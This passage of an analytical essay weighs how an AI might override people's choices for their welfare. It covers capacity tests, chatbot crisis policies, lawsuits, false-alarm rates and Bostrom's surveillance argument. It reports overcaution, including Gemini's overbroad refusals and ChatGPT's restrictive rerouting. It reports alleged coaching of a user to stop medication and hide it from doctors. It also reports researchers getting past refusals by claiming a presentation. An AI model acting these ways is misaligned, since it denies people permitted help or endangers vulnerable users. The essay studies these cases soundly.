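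Under the scale, a patient can also be competent to accept surgery but incompetent to refuse it. If only one answer counts, she isn't really making a choice. The philosopher Mark Wicclair developed this objection, but Den Hartogh thinks it defeats only one version of the scale. In another version, the assessor considers the risk of the whole choice, so the same standard applies to accepting and refusing. A patient who fails it can't validly consent or refuse, and somebody else has to decide for her.

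The more serious objection is that the scale reintroduces a judgement about welfare. Suppose an AI scores capacity from 0 to 10 and requires a score of 3 plus half the expected harm, which is also scored out of 10. Denis scores 7. If the AI rates the loss of his foot at 8 and thinks it 90 per cent likely, the expected harm is 7.2, the required score is 6.6, and he may refuse. If a better forecast shows that he will certainly die of the infection, which the AI rates at 10, the required score becomes 8 and he may not refuse, although his capacity score is still 7. The AI could still report that it never overrides a competent refusal, because it has already counted the harm in deciding who is competent. Den Hartogh calls that kind of promise a tautology.

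He still thinks harm should count. He argues that if only self-government mattered, anyone able to pick between two options would have authority over the choice, and nobody could explain why the law requires more than that. Instead of sorting people into competent and incompetent, he would openly weigh their abilities, the harm, how important the decision is to them and how intrusive the interference would be.

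Bromwich and Millum reply with a fixed standard. They argue that a person needs only the ability to value things to have the power to permit something. To have a claim that others not interfere for the person's own good, the person must also be able to take responsibility for the decision. Their example is Medhi, who has moderate dementia and leukaemia. He wants to give blood, as he has for years, and he may do so because he values helping people and the donation does him no harm. He also wants to join a trial that tests how toxic a drug is, and he remains convinced that it will cure him. Others may interfere with that choice, because he can't take responsibility for a risk he doesn't understand.

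This division suits an AI well. The AI could act on Medhi's wishes whenever they did him little harm, and it would never treat the size of the harm as evidence about his capacity to decide. Bromwich and Millum do think a minor interference might be justified to save even a fully competent adult from grave harm. A designer who agrees should write that exception down as hard paternalism, with its own limit, where people can see it and vote on it.

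*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* defends a scale based on the person's own values. If Denis had always said that driving was what he lived for, the AI could require better evidence of capacity before accepting a refusal that would stop him driving. This keeps other people's idea of a good life out of the test, but it holds Denis to his old values when he may be changing them.

### Support instead of substitution

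Disability rights advocates object to testing capacity at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that oversees the convention concluded that functional tests of capacity are discriminatory because assessors apply them to disabled people, presume to judge the inner workings of another mind, and deny a basic right to anyone who fails. The committee wants states to replace substituted decisions, which someone else makes in the person's supposed best interests, with supported ones. If serious effort doesn't establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

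Many psychiatrists and lawyers think the committee goes too far. A delirious patient may clearly want to pull out the tube keeping him alive, and following his will could kill him. The committee's supporters can answer that his lasting preference is to keep the tube in, but then someone must choose between his wishes, which brings back much of the judgement they wanted to abolish.

The objection has more force against a superintelligence than against a hospital, because the AI would have fewer excuses for not helping. It could explain a treatment to someone in whatever words or pictures suited her, as often as she liked, at the time of day when she thinks most clearly. Many people who now fail the test might pass. It is still unclear how much support helps. *Project DECIDE II*, a randomized trial, is testing support for people with dementia who are planning their future care, and will compare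 care managers' judgements of capacity with those of physicians and psychotherapists.

Support in making decisions can also turn into control, and Article 12 calls for safeguards against undue influence. A floor needs limits on persuasion for competent people, and those limits matter even more for people who need support to decide. As one safeguard, a separate system with no stake in the answer could explain the options again and check whether the person makes the same choice.

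The Act's requirement that incapacity result from an impaired mind or brain is also awkward. Under it, two people who reason equally badly are treated differently because one of them has a diagnosis. An AI could avoid this by applying the test to everyone, but that would make everyone a candidate for supervision.

### Competence beside a superintelligence

Compared with a superintelligence, all humans make poor decisions. In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why adults of normal intelligence may restrict people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good, when unusually gifted people may not do the same to everyone else. If competence is relative, the gifted would have the same justification. Most adults would prefer to treat competence as a threshold. Managing a bank account takes a certain amount of intelligence, and a genius is no more entitled to an account than anyone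 else who meets that threshold.

Wikler saw that this reply depends on how hard the tasks are, which society decides. The majority builds a world it can cope with, and people who are slightly less able fail. A more gifted majority could build a harder world, in which people who are now competent would fail. Where the threshold lies is then partly a question of justice, since a simpler society would protect more people's freedom but somewhat disadvantage those who could handle a more complicated one.

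Wikler returned to the subject in a later chapter, quoted in Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009). He argues that people who manage well on a farm can become incompetent when they move to a city. He asks whether people engineered to be more intelligent would be within their rights to take rights away from the rest, and answers "In a word: yes." Hanson uses this as a test for paternalists, asking whether they would accept the same rule from far superior minds. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones but gives enhanced people no such authority over normal ones.

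That reply works only if the threshold stays fixed when better minds appear, and some reasons for having a threshold don't keep it fixed. Den Hartogh considers the idea that a person gains authority once others have more reason to trust her judgement of her interests than to trust their own. If a superintelligence were the one judging, nobody would reach that point. He rejects the idea as incomplete because governing oneself has value even when it leads to worse decisions. Bromwich and Millum's standard is safer because it depends on what a person can do, which doesn't change when a better judge appears.

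People could fail a capacity test even if nobody raised its standard. The relevant information under the Act includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice. A superintelligence might foresee ten thousand consequences of moving house, and nobody could weigh them all. The designer should limit the test to the main effects, described in terms an ordinary adult could follow.

The AI might also offer people many choices that no human can understand, such as a redesign of one's own memory. By the symmetry argument, people who can't competently refuse such a change can't competently accept it either, so the AI couldn't treat their agreement as permission. It would have to find a simpler version that people could understand, or leave their memories alone.

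### The two triggers compared

Three people show how the triggers differ. Ruth is dying in agony and has refused morphine. Walter, an invented man with advanced dementia, is warm, well fed and cheerful, but he can't follow a conversation about money or medicine. Leila, also invented, lost her husband yesterday. Tonight she wants to die and is too distraught to take in anything her sister tells her.

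| What lets the AI override someone | Ruth | Walter | Leila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare below the floor | It gives her morphine | It leaves him alone | It protects her until she feels better |
| No capacity for the decision | It respects her refusal | It may decide about his money and medicine | It protects her until she can weigh the decision |
| Both together | It respects her refusal | It leaves him alone while he is well | It protects her until either changes |

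The capacity trigger works best for Ruth, at least until the pain stops her from thinking, but it gives the AI too much authority over Walter. His incapacity means that his refusal doesn't settle the matter, but it isn't a reason to intervene, and an AI that treated it as one might keep interfering in his life even though he is content. Under the Act, anyone who decides for him must act in his best interests, so his welfare matters at that point. The combined rule handles Walter better, although it must count harm that is clearly coming, such as when a swindler has a contract for him to sign.

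For Leila, the capacity trigger and the welfare trigger give the same result tonight but may give different results next month. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* points out that a lack of capacity can be temporary, so the AI should put off anything irreversible and hand the decision back when she can make it. But after some weeks she may be calm, understand everything and still want to die. Den Hartogh notes that a depressed patient can fully understand the harm and not care about it. Tests like the MacArthur mostly take a person's present values as given, so Leila might pass.

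In one explanation he describes, the fault lies in her values, which may be short-lived and at odds with the ones she has held for years. He also warns that criticizing someone's present values can easily become moralizing. For an AI, the safer response is a fixed delay, like the one for waivers. The AI would ask her again after some months, without having to declare her incompetent in the meantime.

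The combined rule leaves people who are competent and badly off, like Denis, free to refuse help. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to defend overriding a competent man's refusal, and can't avoid doing so by declaring that he lacks capacity.

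## Crisis policies in today's AI assistants

Many people tell chatbots that they want to die, so AI companies have already had to write rules for when a chatbot should put users' safety ahead of their requests. These rules work like small floors, with a trigger, a response and some part the user can't switch off. But they govern only what the chatbot does, so a user could still die by suicide even if the chatbot followed them perfectly. In this respect they are closer to the floor on an AI's conduct that Kazeev and Phan proposed than to a guarantee about anyone's life.

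### What the rules require

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can change many of them, but only OpenAI can change a "root" rule. One root rule forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. It applies when someone states an intention to die or when the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that he has lost his job and can't pay his rent, and asks where to buy rope. The model should express concern and direct him to a crisis line. Telling him that hardware stores sell rope violates the rule, even if the model first says that it is sorry.

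OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model only says it isn't a therapist, suggests finding one and gives a phone number. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings and never change the subject or end the conversation. These instructions about tone have only user-level authority, so a user can ask for blunter replies but can't make the model drop the root rule.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a business that builds a product on Claude may restrict it to cooking questions, for example, but Claude should still point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided they show no signs of danger. According to Anthropic's December 2025 page on user wellbeing, a separate program scans conversations in the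 Claude app for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and other self-harm, and otherwise have the app follow the user's directions within limits.

Most of this guarantees access to help, not use of it. The chatbot offers a phone number and withholds some information, and nobody has to call. OpenAI has gone further by alerting other people:

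| Measure | Trigger | What happens | Whether the user can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's self-harm rule | Stated intent, or strong signs of risk | The model withholds help with self-harm and offers support and a crisis line | He can ignore the advice but can't switch off the rule |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account a parent has linked | OpenAI notifies the parent | The teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI tells the parent |
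| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | A serious safety risk to a user who has named a contact | OpenAI alerts the contact | Nothing happens unless the user sets it up |
| Claude's referral rule | A risk to someone's life | Claude names emergency services or gives basic safety information | The user can ignore it, and a business can't switch it off |

OpenAI has been more cautious about involving the police. In August 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might refer serious threats to other people. A month later Altman said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and then, if harm was imminent, the authorities.

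### What the rules leave to the user

The same documents protect people's choices in less serious matters. OpenAI writes that it prefers to give instructions the weakest level of authority, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". If a woman asks whether she should leave her boyfriend, the model should help her think about it without answering for her. If she is frightened of a stranger outside her home, the model should tell her to call emergency services, but contacting the police itself would be overstepping.

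In one of OpenAI's examples, a user cooking on a live video call walks away from a lit stove. OpenAI wants the model to stay quiet at first, because a warning would be premature, and to speak up when dark smoke rises from the pan. A welfare floor that followed this example would act on strong signs of imminent danger, not on a forecast made years ahead.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values that now underlie it, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that human agency is one of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".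 The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will decide as if he had already decided it. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would let a superintelligence treat its predictions in almost exactly this way.

The new version also covers people who try to bind themselves in advance. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask him one question, then order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should ask nothing. Denis asked the AI in June to ignore his winter waivers. Under this rule, it would ask him one question in December, then accept the waiver if he confirmed. One question seems about right for a dessert order but too weak a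 safeguard when he could lose a foot.

Anthropic takes a similar view of risk. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only them, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. So both companies have written something like a hybrid target, with a low floor and a lot of freedom above it.

OpenAI's floor still covers more than suicide. In another example under the same root rule, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The model should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone he trusts, and searching for flights is a violation. The capacity trigger applies here because he may be manic and unable to decide well, even though a trip to Iceland is not dangerous in itself. The model judges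 him on a single message, which is much weaker evidence than English law requires, and this is tolerable mainly because he can book the flight himself.

Another root rule forbids relationships with the model that undermine a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. If a hermit wanted ChatGPT to be his only companion, it would have to keep encouraging him to stay in touch with others, however competent he was.

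### How often the rules apply

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman put weekly users at 800 million that month, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The company warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot.

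It also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, before and after an update to GPT-5 that October. An automated grader judged whether the replies complied with OpenAI's own guidelines. Clinicians separately compared the new model's answers with those of an older one, GPT-4o:

| Area | Users showing signs each week | Replies that broke the guidelines, before | After | Fall in undesired answers, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
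|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 23% | 9% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 73% | 8% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 50% | 3% | 42% |

OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. For normal use it reported only that failures had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent, not how many remain. The clinicians' results are also less impressive than the automated ones, although the two comparisons start from different models. The new model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about suicide than GPT-4o, so it still gave nearly half as many.

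The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This limits how well any score can measure success, because a model can't satisfy all the experts when they disagree. The scores also don't show whether people who received better replies were safer afterwards.

Anthropic published similar tests in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, responded appropriately to 98.6 per cent of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86 per cent of longer test conversations. The earlier Opus 4.1 did so in 56 per cent of the longer ones. OpenAI had also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. A floor matters most in long conversations, because people seldom reach a crisis in one message.

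### What outside tests found

In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the lowest-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another.

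Anyone designing a welfare floor has to set its threshold somewhere in that middle range. The study used single questions with no earlier conversation, though, and the companies have since replaced the models it tested.

In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, told chatbots that a user had just lost his job and then asked about tall bridges. Some of the chatbots, including products sold for therapy, answered the question. The same year, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53 per cent of 1,200 replies harmful, and could often get past a refusal by saying that the information was for a presentation.

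In September, NPR (2026) looked for Trusted Contact, a feature OpenAI had introduced in May. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, and neither did a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked the chatbot about it by voice, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature wasn't yet available by voice, and that in typed conversations the model "may" suggest it to someone who is struggling. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

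### How lawsuits and laws changed the rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody had acted on them. OpenAI has denied responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are right, the monitoring detected the risk and ChatGPT offered help as designed, but neither prevented his death.

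A week after the suit, OpenAI announced 120 days of work on new protections. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company had begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that applied safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI added parental alerts at the end of September. In October it revised its Model Spec to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, and in December it added principles for users under 18. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and faced similar suits, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

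New York and California passed laws in the same period. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a way to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a published protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users for help. Companies must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and from July 2027 companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

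Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents families suing OpenAI, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that the company alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. His parents therefore want a chatbot to alert someone, which goes well beyond offering a phone number.

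Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports on a suit filed later that month over the death of Bowen Wan, 31. She died in February after she used GPT-4o to plan a reduction in her epilepsy medicine. Her parents allege that the chatbot wrote the schedule and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

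If Denis asks a chatbot to help him live without a clinic, it can respect his refusal, tell him what will probably happen to his foot and still decline to help him deceive his doctor. Wan's parents object that ChatGPT helped her carry out her choice badly, and perhaps helped to produce it, not that it respected the choice.

### Whether this floor is widening

OpenAI has widened the trigger for its crisis policies. The October 2025 Model Spec emphasized indirect signs more, and the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. In May 2026 the trigger began to include a person's history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced *safety summaries*, short notes on earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. OpenAI reported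 that safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. The company may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity.

Crisis responses have also expanded, from giving a hotline number to alerting parents and, later, trusted contacts. The rules for teenagers have grown fastest. OpenAI asks for extra care with teenagers on dangerous activities, drugs, body image, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

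Other changes loosened restrictions. The Raines allege in their amended complaint that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in 2024 the company told it to stay in the conversation instead. The family calls this a weakening of safeguards. But people in distress may need someone to keep talking to them, and the clinicians who advised OpenAI helped it write warmer replies rather than more refusals. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company would relax some restrictions on adults. So the floor has risen for teenagers and people at risk of suicide, while adults have kept or regained freedom in other matters.

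Much of this looks like correction rather than creep, if the test is whether people raise a floor openly and give reasons. OpenAI announced the changes, and the deaths that prompted them were reasons to make them. The line between suicide and death from other causes may move next, since Wan's case concerns medicine. A chatbot that treated every risky medical choice as a crisis would treat Denis as being in crisis.

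However, the process that produces these corrections puts more pressure on companies over missed cases than over false alarms. Families can sue when a chatbot misses someone in danger, but a man who asks for a shop and gets a crisis message has hardly any claim and little reason to pursue one. SB 243 has a similar imbalance, because it requires companies to count the referrals they make but not how many were unnecessary. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, people who learned of both kinds of error became stricter about what counted as a case as real cases grew rare. A company that learns mostly about missed cases should drift toward flagging more people, whether or not it changes its definition of danger.

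### People flagged without need

OpenAI explains in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that it has to tolerate some mistaken flags in order to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. Such false positives are hard to avoid when a condition is rare.

Other evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that the drawbacks are real. In McBain's study, Gemini was much less likely than the other chatbots to answer questions directly, even questions about basic suicide statistics. McBain told the Associated Press that Google might have gone overboard with its guardrails. In September 2025, many paying users complained that ChatGPT had switched them to a different model during emotional but ordinary conversations. Altman wrote the next month that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental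 health problems.

Protecting teenagers also burdens adults. Altman said in September 2025 that OpenAI would estimate users' ages and treat them as under 18 when in doubt. When OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026, adults it mistook for minors could regain full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie, but this meant giving up some privacy for the sake of a welfare floor for teenagers.

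Companies' own tests find less over-triggering. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 per cent of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies with safety summaries and those without. These results are reassuring about ordinary conversations but less so about borderline cases. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistake can affect a person's next conversation even if they have said nothing new. Neither company gives the share of flagged users who were in no danger.

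ChatGPT could easily mistake Denis for a suicide risk. If he mentioned the rent he owes and then asked where to buy rope, which he needs to tie down a load in his van, ChatGPT should answer with a crisis line, going by OpenAI's own example. He would be annoyed and find a shop another way. The same mistake would be far more serious if it came from a superintelligence that controlled what shops sold him or who came to his door.

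### From a chatbot to a guardian

A chatbot can do little to anyone beyond talking, withholding information and sometimes alerting somebody, and the user can close the app or open a rival's. Companies can therefore set a low threshold for crisis responses, because a false alarm usually takes up only a few moments of the user's time. That reasoning doesn't extend to force, and chatbots provide almost no evidence about how high the threshold for force should be. Alerts are the closest chatbots come to force, since they take away some privacy and can lead to a visit the person didn't want.

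AI companies have also avoided making their models guardians. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Under the October 2025 Spec, a model should do nothing when its root rules conflict. That default is cautious for a system that answers questions, but an AI that had promised to keep Leila alive on the night after her husband's death would break its promise by doing nothing.

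The analogy is more useful for thinking about judgement. OpenAI had hundreds of clinicians to consult, a huge number of conversations to learn from and strong reasons to get this right. It still ended up with guidelines on which experts disagree roughly a quarter of the time, and models that break them in hard cases. A superintelligence would probably read people far better, but the clinicians disagree partly about what a good response is, and reading the patient better wouldn't settle that.

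OpenAI also sets the welfare floor alone. It asks the public for comments and publishes each version of its rules, which makes changes visible, but it can revise a root rule at any time and its users have no vote. Users can switch to another chatbot, but they might not be able to if a single superintelligence served everyone.

Trusted Contact is the measure that most resembles a floor people could accept from a more powerful AI. An adult decides while he is well who should be told if he is later in danger, so the exception to his privacy is his own decision rather than the company's. However, no alert goes out for someone who never sets it up, and the people who most need one may be the least likely to prepare. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert whom NPR interviewed, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. An AI with a welfare floor could do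 the same by asking each adult early on what it should do if he later refused help, and asking again every few years.

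## What enforcing a floor costs in privacy and liberty

Even if every adult has told the AI what to do in a crisis, the AI still has to notice the crisis. It can't promise that nobody will fall below the floor unless it knows who is close to falling, and some of those people will never tell it. It therefore has to watch everyone, including people who will never need help, and it will sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. People who know that it is watching may also hold back from things they would otherwise say or do.

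How much the AI needs to know depends on whether the floor guarantees access or use. If Denis is only entitled to treatment for his foot, the AI needs to know that its offer reached him and that he is free to accept it. If it has to make sure he keeps the foot, it needs to know whether he changed the dressing this morning.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 are below the floor. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would find 900 people who need help and flag 9,990 who don't, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be right. If a better detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. A superintelligence might do better still. But both detectors have to examine all 1,000,000 people, so greater ability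 reduces false alarms without reducing surveillance.

| People below the floor, per million | Share of others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The last row shows the situation after the AI has helped most of the people below the floor. Real cases are rarer, so about half of the better detector's alarms are false, even though the detector hasn't changed. If it checks everyone daily and its errors are independent, a person who is never in trouble has about a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year.

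Both detectors also miss a tenth of the people below the floor. Making a detector more sensitive would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. An AI that gives the floor lexical priority would accept almost any number of false alarms, because they count against a more sensitive detector only if the resulting interventions push someone below the floor.

Detectors that work from people's writing have been much cruder than either of these. *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?* found that Instagram captions did not predict acute suicidality. It also cites an earlier model that caught 81 per cent of its suicidal participants but cleared only 56 per cent of the others. If 1,000 people in a population of a million were suicidal, a model with those rates would wrongly flag about 440,000 people, and roughly one alarm in 540 would be right. The researchers tested the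 model on a study sample, not the general public, so these figures only illustrate how badly a seemingly useful test can do when cases are rare.

### Suicide alerts and police visits

In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos that might express suicidal thoughts. According to Facebook (2018), a trained employee reviews each flagged post. If the person seems to be at risk, Facebook shows them a helpline number and suggests contacting a friend, and it may call the local authorities if the danger looks imminent. *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (MPR News, 2018) reports that the software led to about 100 such calls in its first month and 3,500 in a year. The company didn't use it in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

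These figures count calls, but they don't show how many of the people were in danger or were safer afterwards. In one of four police reports that the New York Times reviewed, officers made a woman go to hospital for screening after Facebook flagged her post (Advisory Board, 2019). *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a Facebook employee in Texas who reportedly alerted police in India about a 21-year-old man's suicide note. Officers went to his home, and Indian law lets them authorize psychiatric intervention without the person's consent.

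The software also had to look beyond the person it was assessing. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* explains that comments such as "Are you OK?" are a strong sign that friends are taking a threat seriously, so the model used them, with names removed. An AI that maintains a floor would likewise learn a lot about Ines's unhappy marriage from her sister's messages, and her sister may never have agreed to that.

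In many countries, the person who answers such an alarm is a police officer. Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, studied 10,615 people whom US police shot and wounded or killed between 2015 and 2020. In 2,454 cases there were signs of mental illness or substance use, and 67 per cent of these people died, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Of the 2,454 encounters, 91 began as wellbeing checks and another 563 as responses to a suicidal or behavioural crisis. The researchers found a clinician or other non-police responder at the scene in only 21.

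About four in five of these people had threatened or used violence against others, and about half had a gun, but 245 showed signs only of self-harm. The study covers only encounters that ended in a shooting, so it doesn't measure how often wellbeing checks go wrong. Most checks probably end quietly. An earlier analysis, *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police in the United States* (2024), found that shootings linked to wellbeing checks were among the most likely to be fatal. It recommends sending someone other than the police to meet social needs, among other measures.

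A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a message, as with chatbots. But if each of the first detector's 9,990 false alarms brings two armed officers to the door, a few of those visits may end in injuries that the floor was meant to prevent. A superintelligence wouldn't have to send anyone armed, but it could still do serious harm by freezing a bank account or keeping someone in hospital because of a mistaken forecast.

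### What people do when they know

Restraint is harder to measure than false alarms, because nobody keeps a record of what people decided not to say or read. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney estimated it from Wikipedia traffic. He reported in 2016 that views of articles on topics related to terrorism had fallen by nearly 30 per cent after June 2013, when the press published Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance. Reading these articles was legal, and the government had accused none of the readers of anything. Penney compared these articles with others, but other changes in the news could still explain part of the drop.

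A Finnish experiment came closer to what a floor might involve. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households for six months and logged their computer and phone use. The participants reported annoyance, anxiety and sometimes rage, and found ways to keep parts of their lives out of view. Many gradually got used to the equipment, even some who disliked it. This could be reassuring or worrying, since people used to surveillance are less likely to vote against it. Ten households that volunteered are also a poor guide to people who would have refused.

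People might be less guarded with an AI that only tried to help them than with a government that could imprison them. But any subjects they still held back on would probably be the ones the floor depends on. If Leila, whose husband has just died, knows that the AI will intervene if she tells her sister she wants to die, she may say nothing. She would then miss a conversation that might have helped her, and the AI would lose evidence that she was at risk. Daily Dot quoted a critic of Facebook's system who worried about people with serious mental illness who already believe that someone is spying on them, and an AI that monitored them to enforce the floor would make that belief true.

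### Bostrom's case for extensive monitoring

The best-known argument for monitoring everyone concerns mass destruction, not welfare. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a metal object and some glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which today would mean more than 8,000 people. Since nobody could confiscate all the glass, the police would have to catch these people while they were still preparing.

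Bostrom describes what this might take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an officer reviews it and can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, only about 1 per cent of arrests would be correct, compared with 8 per cent for the first detector above.

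He argues that the danger of a black ball is one reason in favour of such monitoring, and a stronger one the more probable a black ball is. He adds that a government couldn't build the system in a few days once the danger became obvious, so it might have to exist beforehand. But he doesn't conclude that anyone should build it, and told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He acknowledges that the system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that people who think everything is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

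*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the danger by arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is true, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can avoid the dangerous ones. He also argues that totalitarian rule produces some of the people who want to destroy civilization, so heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. His main example is a character in a science fiction novel, which illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

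Others doubt that the watchers would use their power well. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a state with total surveillance could stay rich and powerful without preventing disasters, and might even cause them. He thinks vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered virus instead. One reader answered that Bostrom defines a black ball as something ordinary defences can't stop. Another suggested that many AI safety researchers would welcome a properly aligned superintelligence with access to surveillance data. Tabarrok replied that this is almost empty, because "properly aligned" already means that things would go well. Likewise, the designers of an AI that enforces a welfare floor would have to establish that it would watch people only to protect them, and can't assume this when they decide how much it may see.

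Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports much less monitoring for a welfare floor than for stopping plotters. A plotter the police miss may destroy a city, whereas Denis loses a foot if the AI misses his ulcer. Bostrom also limits his case to activities that a very large majority strongly condemns, which doesn't cover neglecting a wound or betting the rent. The danger is that tags meant for plotters might already exist and, like Volokh's street cameras, would be cheap to extend to welfare. Bostrom suggests *structured transparency*, in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and each sees only the information it needs. An AI's designers could use this to keep monitoring for plotters separate from monitoring for welfare, provided the parties remain independent of one another and of the AI.

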